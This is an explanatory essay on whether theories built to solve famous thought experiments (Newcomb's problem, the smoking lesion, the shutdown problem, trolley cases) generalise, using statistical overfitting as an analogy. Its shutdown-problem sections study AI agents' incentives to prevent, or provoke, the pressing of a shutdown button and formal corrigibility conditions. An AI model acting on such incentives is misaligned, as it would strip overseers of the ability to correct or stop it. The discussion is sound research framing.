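# Theories built to solve a single canonical thought experiment, and how well they generalize

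## What are the four thought experiments, and what is a theory supposed to do with them?

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that people use to test a theory or come up with one. Someone describes the situation in a few lines, asks what it would be rational or permissible to do, and compares the answer, or verdict, with what the theory implies. A few thought experiments have become canonical, meaning that they are so well known in a field that a new theory has to address them to be taken seriously.

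Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion come from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. The shutdown problem comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and the trolley cases come from ethics. Each prompted theories that appealed mainly because they got that case right. It matters more whether such a theory is right about anything else, since few people will ever face a trolley case or a near-perfect predictor. A theory shows transfer when it succeeds on cases that played no part in its design.

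The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, compared principles of this sort to scientific laws. Measurements can support a law, which then supports a prediction about a point nobody has measured yet. Likewise, for Nozick, the simplest principle that covers the accepted judgements a, b, c and d supports a further judgement e. The principle is useful because it supports new judgements such as e, but these may be wrong if its author has overfitted it, matching the old judgements so closely that it does worse on new ones.

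### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented this puzzle in 1960, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers. In the usual version today, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. Nozick asked readers to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor but gave no figure for its reliability. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a predictor who was right in 99% of previous cases, so expected payoffs can be calculated.

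Two ordinary principles of choice lead to different decisions here. The first is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome to the agent (its utility) by its probability and adding up the products. The second, dominance, is to choose one option over another if it turns out better whatever the world is like.

A dominance argument works only if the states of the world are independent of the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter in Wolfgang Schwarz's course text, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she has more fun if she doesn't study, so she shouldn't. She forgets that studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose passing without fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with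 fun 5 and failing with fun −2. If her chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Theories disagree about what kind of independence is needed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires that the act give no evidence about the state, while causal decision theory (CDT) requires that the act have no causal influence on it.

The difference shows up in the formulas. Write Cr(S) for the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state S, Cr(S | A) for that degree of belief given that the agent does A, and U(A, S) for the utility of doing A in state S. Then:

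EDT: value of A = the sum, over all states S, of Cr(S | A) × U(A, S)

CDT: value of A = the sum, over all states S, of Cr(S) × U(A, S), where the acts have no causal effect on which S holds

An agent who follows EDT treats the act as evidence and updates on it, while an agent who follows CDT keeps the probabilities of the states fixed and considers only what the act would cause. MacDermott and colleagues write the expected utility as E[U | D = d] for EDT and E[U | do(D = d)] for CDT, where D is the decision. The "do" marks an intervention that sets the decision from outside, so that it no longer carries information about whatever would normally have produced it.

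With utility measured in dollars, the payoffs are these:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, with a 99% accurate predictor:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Under CDT, the agent has some degree of belief p that the million is in the box, and p is the same for both options because neither can change what is in the box. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the choice.

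The predictor's accuracy matters under EDT, but it doesn't need to be nearly perfect for EDT to favour one-boxing. If the accuracy is q, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000 × q + $1,001,000 × (1 − q), or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. EDT therefore favours one-boxing when q is greater than 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. At 60% accuracy, the expected values are $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is low because the $1,000,000 prize is so much larger than the guaranteed $1,000. If the guaranteed prize were $500,000, the threshold would be 75%.

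One-boxers point out that people who took one box nearly always left with a million, while people who took both nearly always left with a thousand. Schwarz gives the two-boxers' reply by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice without hearing it. Schwarz compares the rich one-boxers to blonde people in front of two buttons marked "blonde" and "dark", where pressing the button that matches one's hair pays a million to blondes and a thousand to everyone else. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but it doesn't follow that a dark-haired person should have pressed it. The analogy has some force, but a one-boxer can answer that taking a box is a choice, unlike hair colour.

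### The smoking lesion

In the second decision problem, intuition tends to go against EDT. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion, or in some versions a gene, causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. In the version in Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Susan would enjoy smoking but knows that it is correlated with cancer, and she has to decide whether she should smoke.

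Schwarz traces the idea to the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which promoted such a common cause to explain away the cancer statistics. In his toy model, smoking without cancer is worth 1, neither smoking nor cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9, and cancer without smoking −10. The chance of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so Susan should abstain. Under CDT, smoking is worth exactly 1 more than abstaining, because Susan either has the lesion or doesn't, and smoking won't change that.

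To most people abstaining looks silly here. Susan would give up a pleasure to avoid receiving bad news, and the bad news would be just as true without the cigarette. Yet the formulas treat the case the same way as Newcomb's problem: the act is evidence of something the agent cares about and has no effect on it. Anyone who one-boxes because EDT favours it has some explaining to do about Susan. (Defenders of EDT reply that her craving already tells her whatever the smoking would, an argument known as the tickle defence.)

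### The shutdown problem

An AI agent can usually get more of whatever it is pursuing by running than by being off. With almost any goal, then, a capable agent has an incentive to stop people switching it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this worry into a small formal model with three steps. The agent acts. The programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function with these properties:

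1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build further agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent does its normal work as well as it can.

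The obvious combination is to use the normal function when nobody presses the button and the shutdown function when somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept losses to keep the button unpressed. If the reward is too high, it will accept losses to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that the programmers rush to press it. In 2015 they knew of no function that met all five conditions.

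### The switch and the footbridge

The trolley cases began as a side example in an essay on abortion, Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent person and having that person executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Foot wanted to know why we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman, while most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent person.

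Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) presents the two cases that became canonical. In the switch case, the trolley's driver has fainted and a bystander is standing next to a switch. The bystander can turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to drop a heavy weight in front of it, and the only such weight available is a large man leaning over the railing. Pushing him will kill him and save the five. Thomson judged that the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everyone who had heard the footbridge case said one may not push the man. Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020) traces the footbridge case and the name "trolley problem" to an earlier paper that Thomson published in 1976.

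The two verdicts are puzzling only together, because the numbers are the same and it is hard to find a difference between the cases that matters morally.

### Which verdicts do people share?

A theory gains little by matching a verdict that half the field rejects. Survey figures are available for three of the cases. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 philosophical questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the rows add up to slightly over 100%.

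| Case | Answer | Opposite answer | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: 31.19% | Two boxes: 39.03% | 30.81% | 1,071 |
| Switch | Turn the trolley: 63.42% | Don't: 13.31% | 24.88% | 1,736 |
| Footbridge | Push: 21.95% | Don't: 56.03% | 22.64% | 1,740 |

Philosophers do not share a verdict on Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers lead but fall well short of a majority, and 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Specialists favor two-boxing much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. This may reflect their expertise, or years of working with causal decision theory may have led them to see the case through it, which would make their verdict poor independent evidence for the theory. With only 48 people and no record of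 what they thought beforehand, we can't tell which explanation is right.

Among philosophers who took a side, the majority for turning the trolley at the switch was nearly five to one, and the majority against pushing the man off the footbridge was about five to two. But more than a fifth of philosophers would push, which is far from Thomson's "everybody". Thomson also asked what is permissible, whereas Bourget and Chalmers asked what one ought to do, so somebody who thinks that turning the trolley is allowed but not required had no natural answer. The trolley problem exists only for people who hold both majority verdicts, and the totals are consistent with that being anywhere from roughly 19% to 56% of respondents.

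### Three uses of a case

People put these cases to three different uses, and it matters for transfer which one is in play.

The most familiar use is as a counterexample. If a theory implies a false verdict about a case, the theory is false. A Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), uses Newcomb's problem this way. It holds that dominance gives the rational choice, so the problem refutes Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the standard form of EDT. Egan describes the case against EDT as resting on examples like Susan's. Thomson used the bystander at the switch against Foot in the same way. Foot had distinguished the tram driver, who must injure either five people or one, from the judge, who must injure one to aid five, and held that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid. Thomson took this to imply that killing one is worse than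 letting five die. But the bystander, unlike the driver, kills nobody by doing nothing, so if the bystander may still throw the switch, the principle is wrong.

An argument of this form is only as strong as the verdict it relies on. Someone sure enough of the theory can keep it and reject the verdict, as committed one-boxers and two-boxers routinely do with each other's arguments.

A case can also be a source of ideas, and then the verdict on it matters less. Schwarz concedes that Newcomb's problem is science fiction that nobody ever faces, but says philosophers care about it because it exposes a general question that ordinary choices hide, which is whether the norms of rational choice involve causation at all. Foot's tram driver led to the distinction between duties not to injure and duties to aid, and Thomson valued the trolley problem partly because it forces moral theorists to use the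 concept of a right. An idea found this way may be good even if the case was odd or the verdict mistaken. But it needs support from other cases, because the fact that this one suggested it is no evidence that it is true.

The shutdown problem differs from both groups because it specifies something to build. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) places it in a neglected third branch of decision theory. The descriptive branch concerns how agents actually behave, the normative branch concerns how rational agents behave, and Thornley's "constructive decision theory" concerns how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create ones that do. Thornley describes the problem as more one of engineering than philosophy. The task is to create an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.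 The older five conditions are also still used, and Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction.

This changes what a theorist is free to vary. In Newcomb's problem, the situation is fixed and people argue over what a rational agent would do in it. In the shutdown problem, the theorist stipulates the desired behaviour and chooses the agent. A philosopher who finds that ordinary rational agents would resist shutdown therefore has a reason to build another kind of agent, even one whose preferences would look strange in a human. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems, whose code others can copy or inspect, may often face situations like Newcomb's. The designers of those systems would then need a specification for these situations too, but they would first have to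 decide whether they wanted a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

Success and failure are also judged differently, because a proof can establish that an agent with certain preferences leaves the button alone, and surveys of intuitions are irrelevant to that result. The proof doesn't establish whether anyone can train a real system to have those preferences, or whether the specification asked for the right thing. Soares and colleagues wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. They did not expect to fit real agents with literal shutdown buttons, and used the button as a small model to begin understanding correction in general. Corrigibility in their sense also includes letting the programmers alter the system, not deceiving them, and repairing safety measures that break, so an agent could meet all five conditions on the button and still resist an attempt to rewrite its goals.

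## What can overfitting mean when the data are judgements about imagined cases?

Overfitting comes from statistics, where the data are measurements, and several philosophers now apply the idea to theories built on verdicts about imagined cases. The comparison is useful but fails in places, which are easier to find after working through the statistical version.

### Two curves through four points

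Suppose that y is really equal to x, and someone measures y at four places with a slightly unreliable instrument. The readings are (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9), (3, 3.2) and (4, 3.8). The cubic y = −0.2x³ + 1.45x² − 2.15x + 2 passes through all four points exactly. The least-squares line, which makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible, is y = 0.94x + 0.15, and it misses the readings by at most 0.23. The cubic fits the readings better, but at x = 6, where the true value is 6, the line gives 5.79 and the cubic gives −1.9.

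The cubic goes wrong because it treats the instrument's errors as part of the pattern. It has four adjustable numbers, or parameters, for four readings, so it could have passed through almost any readings at all. More data won't help somebody who still insists on an exact fit. Suppose a fifth reading, at x = 5, comes out at 5.1. The cubic gave 2.5 there, so the exact fitter has to move to a curve with a fifth parameter, and the prediction for x = 6 jumps:

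| Prediction at x = 6 | Exact curve | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|
| From four readings | −1.9 | 5.79 |
| From five readings | 11.1 | 5.99 |

How much misfit should one put up with for the sake of a simpler curve? The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found an answer in the 1970s, and Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought it to philosophers' attention in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). Take a model, meaning a family of hypotheses such as all straight lines, and find the member that makes the data most probable. That probability is the likelihood L. The model's score is then

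log L − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. Akaike wanted the model that would do best on average over all the data sets that the same source might produce. A flexible model gets an unearned bonus on the data used to tune it, and on average the bonus comes to one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, so he subtracted it.

Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, illustrates this with 100 tosses of a coin. One model fixes the chance of heads at 1/2, and the other has one adjustable parameter, which lets the chance take any value. If 55 tosses land heads, the fair-coin model has a log-likelihood of −69.31, and the adjustable model, set to 0.55, has a slightly better one of −68.81. If another 100 tosses give 42 heads, the estimate of 0.55 scores worse than the fair-coin model, which still scores −69.31. A rule that subtracts 1 for the adjustable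 parameter lowers that model's original score to −69.81, so it favours the fair-coin model from the start. Under this rule, anyone who sees between 43 and 57 heads in 100 tosses should go on treating the coin as fair.

Forster and Sober hoped Akaike's result would explain why simpler and less ad hoc theories predict better in general. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, thinks they overreached by extending it from curve-fitting to cases such as the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy, which didn't depend essentially on random error. Akaike's derivation assumes random noise, plenty of data, and a true hypothesis somewhere inside the model. It doesn't assume that nature is simple or yield a general preference for simple theories. Norton thinks appeals to simplicity always stand in for some background fact about the subject.

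The four readings illustrate his point, although they are far fewer than anyone would use in practice. If the instrument's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the cubic's log-likelihood is about 1.0 higher than the line's. The penalty for its two extra parameters is 2, so the line scores better. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the cubic's advantage rises to 4.1 and it scores better. The right amount of complexity therefore depends on how noisy the data are, and nobody has a comparable figure for the noise in verdicts about imagined cases.

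### Does it matter which came first, the theory or the data?

Theories built around a famous case accommodate its verdict, because they were designed to fit it. A theory predicts a verdict when it fits without having been designed to. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that this distinction doesn't depend on whether the theory or the result came first. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, yet Einstein is usually credited with predicting it, because it seemingly played no part in how he built the theory. By the same standard, a thought experiment from 1969 can be a fresh test of a theory from 2020, if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory.

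Most people feel that a theory gains more support from predicting data than from accommodating it. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the theorist's methods fail to guard against overfitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes their example. Penny Predictor builds a theory on the first part of a data set and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator has the whole set and fits her theory to all of it. If the two arrive at the same theory, or if we can work out Akaike scores for both, it makes no difference that Penny predicted and Annie accommodated. But if we can't see the theories or don't know how Penny and Annie built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no comparable evidence for Annie.

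Sometimes accommodation is harmless even without a safeguard. Deborah Mayo's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is calculating a class's average test score from the individual scores. The resulting claim was built from the data, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. John Worrall thinks the problem comes from free parameters. Planets sometimes seem to reverse direction in the sky. This follows directly from Copernicus's idea that the earth is itself a moving planet, whereas Ptolemy's astronomers had to add extra circles and adjust them to reproduce the reversals. The same observations therefore supported Copernicus's central idea but gave little support to Ptolemy's. Similarly, we can ask whether the verdict of a theory of choice or ethics on the famous case follows from its central idea or from a clause that the author could have written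 differently.

Dellsén, meanwhile, finds an advantage on the other side. A scientist who already has a hypothesis has a motive to bend the data towards it, perhaps without noticing. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new radiation, N-rays, after seeing sparks look slightly brighter than they should have. More than 40 French scientists said they had seen the effect too, and it didn't exist. Someone who collects data before having any hypothesis can't bend them to fit it. Dellsén expresses the consequence with a rule for updating on uncertain data:

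new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not-D) × new P(not-D)

H is the hypothesis, and D is the claim that the data are accurate. Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if D is true and 0.3 if D is false. If we are 95% confident in D, the probability of H is 0.775, and if we are 80% confident, it is 0.70. Dellsén doesn't deny that prediction has advantages of its own, and thinks that a healthy science needs both prediction and accommodation.

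The N-ray story ought to worry philosophers more than physicists, because in philosophy the person who holds a theory very often also makes the judgements used to test it. A committed two-boxer who meets a new decision problem will usually work out what causal decision theory recommends before forming any other opinion, and it would be surprising if the answer didn't influence how the case then struck them. Verdicts from before a theory existed are at least free of this influence. So a new verdict that a theory predicts may give it much more credit than an old verdict it accommodates, even though the new verdict may be worse data.

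### Williamson's case against the counterexample method

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Williamson (2023) calls rejecting theories by counterexample "error-fragile", a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because one mistaken verdict can eliminate a true theory that nobody will then reconsider. Natural scientists rarely reject a theory over a single observation. They may set an awkward result aside as an anomaly until a rival theory explains both it and everything else.

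Philosophers have a form of replication. A verdict normally becomes standard only when most of the people whose work it affects find it persuasive for themselves, and Williamson cites recent experiments in which lay people mostly agreed with the professionals. This catches individual slips but not errors that everybody makes, and Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, argues that there are plenty of these. People rely on shared rules of thumb that are fast and usually right. One is that small changes don't matter. If we are told that Mary was in London when a man whistled at her, and that she took a step towards him and slapped him, we assume that she was still in London when she slapped him, although some steps do lead out of London. If we applied the same rule each time a man lost a hair, we would conclude that he never goes bald. Verdicts that come from such a rule can be false even though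 everyone finds them convincing, and Williamson calls these "fool's counterexamples".

Even if each of 40 verdicts had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 were right would be only about 13%. A theorist who insists on matching all 40 is therefore probably building at least one mistake into the theory, like the person who put the cubic through all four readings.

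Adding a clause to a philosophical definition is like adding a parameter to a model. If the definition lets in too much, the theorist adds a condition, and if it leaves something out, the theorist adds another way to satisfy it. Williamson thinks this happened in the decades-long attempt to define knowledge after Edmund Gettier's counterexamples of 1963. A theorist who is free to add clauses can match any verdict, so a false one never stands out, whereas under a less flexible theory it would at least look odd beside the rest.

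Williamson admits that nobody can literally count the degrees of freedom in most philosophical theories. Even in mathematics, the count is an unreliable guide to which curve to prefer. A wave with three parameters can pass through points that lie on a cubic, which needs four, if the wave's frequency is high enough, but no scientist would prefer the wave for having fewer parameters. Adding parameters is also not always a mistake. Williamson treats Saul Kripke's addition of possible worlds to the formal models of necessity, between 1959 and 1963, as a great success.

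This lets critics allege overfitting in any theory they think has too many clauses, but makes the allegation hard to prove. The better evidence in Williamson's own example is that definition after definition failed on the next case somebody thought of, and the series didn't seem to be converging. But those cases were also judged by intuition, so this evidence is only as reliable as the later verdicts.

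### Powers on ethics

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers applies the worry to ethics. She distinguishes a moral law, which holds without exception and makes acts right or wrong, from a moral model, which predicts what is right from a description of a situation. Like models in biology, a moral model can be simplified, even strictly false, and still be useful. But it has to predict well, because people want to know what to do in situations that no theorist has considered.

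Powers's example of overfitting is Kant on marriage. Kant held that one must treat humanity in every person always as an end and never merely as a means, a principle that doesn't mention men or women. He also held that husbands were superior to their wives, a common opinion around him. Powers doesn't claim to describe how Kant reasoned, but she shows that fitting the principle to this opinion requires an extra parameter about husbands. The enlarged model matches the local data, but it also predicts that inequality in income and public life is fine. It treats a prejudice the same as a sound judgement because nothing in it distinguishes the two. She sees the same habit in how ethicists now revise principles to suit ever more intricate trolley cases, of which the index to one of Frances Kamm's books lists 25.

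The standard scientific remedies for overfitting don't help Powers much. Scientists hold back part of their data to check the finished model, but ethicists have few good cases to spare and no obvious way of choosing which to hold back. Simplicity can decide between models that are otherwise equal, but in ethics it is hard to tell when they are. Agreement among models doesn't help either, because the models agree on promise-breaking and disagree on the cases where we want help. Fitting only the correct verdicts is not a useful remedy because it just means getting better at ethics.

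Powers therefore turns to the descriptions that go into the model. In her view, theorists should prioritize cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harm one to save many" generates both the switch and the footbridge, so a model built on one should also account for the other. In one of Kamm's cases, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five people, and the body of the person on the side track would stop it. Powers suspects the rule would need an extra clause to generate this case, and thinks a modeller may be entitled to leave it out.

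This is sensible advice, but it leaves the theorist free to choose the generating rule, and that choice decides which cases count. A theorist with an awkward counterexample can always find a rule that doesn't generate it. (The tractor case looks very much like harming one to save many.) Powers acknowledges that she has no general way of telling when a rule is too complex. Choosing the rule before finding out which cases are awkward would guard against this. Her permission to set cases aside also applies only to models. Someone who claims to have found the moral law, or the correct theory of rational choice, still has to account for the tractor case.

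### Where the comparison with statistics breaks down

The most obvious difference is the size of the data set. Akaike's correction needs a large one, while a theory of rational choice may rest on half a dozen cases, several of them invented to challenge conclusions drawn from the others. These cases are far from a random sample of the decisions people face, and there is no formula for how many clauses of a theory six verdicts can support.

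There is also no agreed truth to check these judgements against. As Powers says, a forecaster who predicted clouds can look at the sky, but someone who predicted that one should turn the trolley has no similar way to check. Philosophers can compare a theory's answer with another verdict, or with a general principle they find compelling, but either could be wrong. In some cases, anyone can run the case and check the outcome, such as how much money an agent ends up with or whether a program leaves a button alone. People may still disagree about whether that outcome settles what was rational.

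The errors also differ in kind. Akaike's method deals with noise, which pushes some readings up and others down. A rule of thumb that everyone shares pushes a whole family of verdicts the same way. If the instrument had read exactly 1 too high every time, a straight line would have fitted the readings about as well as before and been wrong everywhere. So Williamson's preference for stiff theories helps more with stray errors than with the shared ones that concern him most. His partial answer is that these rules of thumb sometimes produce contradictory verdicts, which are a sign of error because no theory can accommodate them all.

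The last difference favours the counterexample method. A principle meant to hold in every possible case is false if it fails in one, whereas a fitted line isn't refuted by missing a reading by 0.1, because nobody expected it to match every reading exactly. Worries about overfitting only affect how sure one should be that the failure is real. If a theory implies that Susan should give up smoking, someone who is 95% sure that she needn't can't consistently give the theory more than a 5% chance of being true. Williamson's argument gives that person reasons to ask whether 95% was too high.

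Even that doubt mostly goes away in mathematics, where Williamson allows that a counterexample is decisive once someone has proved that it is one. Much of the work on the shutdown problem consists of theorems. If someone proves that an agent with certain preferences would accept a loss to keep the button unpressed, a shared illusion is probably not responsible for the result. A theory of shutdown can still fail to transfer, but the cause will usually lie in the theorem's assumptions.

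### Three faults that go by one name

People say "overfitted" of theories that have gone wrong in quite different ways, and the repairs are different.

The verdict itself may be wrong. If Susan ought to abstain after all, then every theory designed to let her smoke has a false judgement built into it, however simple and elegant it is. The remedy is to re-examine the verdict, but a theorist who wants to reject one should have to give good reasons. Williamson asks anyone who blames a verdict on a shared rule of thumb to state the rule, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it produces that verdict. Otherwise the theorist is only applying a general scepticism to the one case that conflicts with their theory.

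A theory can also give the right verdict but depend on an incidental detail of the case. Suppose that one-boxing is correct, and a theorist proposes the rule "never take a guaranteed prize that stands beside a closed box". The rule gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, but it also tells people to give up the guaranteed $1,000 when a coin toss determined whether the closed box was filled. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and changing the details of the case will usually expose it.

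A theory can also give the right verdict on a case for the right reason and still fail at the real task because the case omits something the task contains. Suppose that y depends on temperature as well as on x, but all four readings were taken on the same afternoon. No choice of curve will help, because the readings contain no information about the effect of temperature. The shutdown button case may have this problem, since accepting correction involves more than a button. Psychologists have a related concern about experiments, which they call external validity. More verdicts on the same case won't reveal what it omits, so someone has to examine the real task.

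### Four tests of transfer

New cases are the most direct test. The theorist takes a case that played no part in building the theory, works out what the theory implies, and compares this with a verdict that people reached without knowing the theory's answer. Dellsén's argument is the reason for the last condition, which is hard to meet because the people best able to understand a new decision problem mostly have a favourite decision theory. New cases also vary in how much they differ from the original. Newcomb's problem with different sums of money tests very little, whereas a case from the task the theory is meant for can reveal an omission that no variant of the original would.

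The second test alters the details of the original case. A theory implies which features matter, so one can check whether the verdict stays the same when a supposedly irrelevant feature changes, and whether it changes when a supposedly decisive one does. Causal decision theory, for instance, implies that the predictor's accuracy makes no difference in Newcomb's problem. If two-boxers became much less confident as the accuracy rose from 60% to 99%, that would suggest that the theory didn't fully capture their judgement, or that the judgement was unstable. The changes should be big enough to notice. Over a long series of tiny changes, assuming that small changes don't matter can lead people to extend a verdict from a case where it is true to one where it is false.

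Counting the theorist's free choices gives some idea of the risk of overfitting before any new case turns up. A literal count is usually impossible, but we can ask whether the theory could have been adjusted to fit the opposite verdict. If redefining one term or describing the agent's options a little differently would have been enough, then matching the accepted verdict is weak evidence for the theory. Some choices are also hidden. Norton imagines a modeller who takes a model with two parameters, sets one of them to the value that fits best, and presents the result as a simpler model with one. Akaike's formula gives this model a better score because it counts only the declared parameters. A philosopher hides choices in much the same way by trying several definitions against the famous cases, settling on one, and presenting it as the natural definition.

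That leaves independent reasons for the principle, which would still be reasons if nobody had ever described the famous case. Examples are an argument from what choice or harm is, or the principle's success in some other field. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that trading fit against simplicity is a good guide only among models that one has some positive reason to consider apart from the current data. Without that restriction, a theorist could write down "take one box when there is a predictor, and smoke when there is a lesion". This rule is short and perfectly fits the judgements of anyone who holds both verdicts. But the first clause lends no support to the second, and together they give no guidance about a third case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marc Lange calls such theories arbitrary conjunctions and thinks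 that accommodation tends to produce them. Independent reasons can be mistaken too, and some turn out to rest indirectly on intuitions about cases, so it is worth asking where a supposedly general principle first came from.

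## What do a clear success and a clear failure look like?

Two puzzles are old enough to show how theories built on a single case can turn out. The St. Petersburg game, a gambling problem from the 18th century, led to the modern idea of utility. Gettier's two stories about a man called Smith, published in 1963, set off decades of attempts to define knowledge.

### The St Petersburg game

Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. How much is a ticket worth? The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is $2ⁿ, so every possible outcome adds exactly $1 to the expected payoff:

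1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum that gives the game's expected payoff grows without limit, so people who value gambles by their expected payoff should pay everything they own for a ticket. Yet half of all players win only $2, and three-quarters win $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in a 1713 letter, using a die instead of a coin.

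His cousin Daniel answered it in a Latin paper of 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He proposed valuing a gamble by the expected utility of the money rather than its expected amount. He also assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what one already has, so an extra ducat is worth ten times as much to someone with 100 ducats as to someone with 1,000. Adding up these small gains makes utility the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

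For a player with no other wealth, a prize of $2ⁿ has a utility of n × log 2. The first head takes two tosses on average, because 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2. The expected utility is therefore 2 × log 2, or log 4, which is the utility of a guaranteed $4, so the ticket is worth $4 to this player. The prizes in the 1738 paper are half as large and start at 1 ducat, so the figure there is 2 ducats. Richer players should value the game more, but not by much. With the 1738 prizes, it is worth about 3 ducats to someone who has 10 and about 6 to someone who has 1,000.

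### Ships and cargoes

Bernoulli wrote that the game had inspired his theory, but in his paper he applied it to trade before he discussed the game. Caius, a merchant, has goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles if they reach St Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is only 500 rubles, so a merchant who maximizes expected payoff should not buy the insurance. With logarithmic utility, Caius should buy it if he has less than 5,043 rubles apart from the cargo, and an insurer should be willing to sell it if he has more than 14,243 rubles. Both can therefore gain from the same contract, which is impossible if only expected payoffs matter, because whatever one side expects to gain the other expects to lose.

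The theory also explains why merchants spread their risks. Sempronius has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 ducats abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The expected payoff is 7,200 ducats no matter how he divides the goods, but with logarithmic utility the shipment is worth 6,751 ducats to him if he sends it all in one ship and 7,033 if he splits it between two.

Merchants were buying insurance long before 1738, so this wasn't a prediction of anything new. But as Dellsén argued, what matters is whether the facts were used to build the theory, and Bernoulli hadn't adjusted the logarithm to fit shipping.

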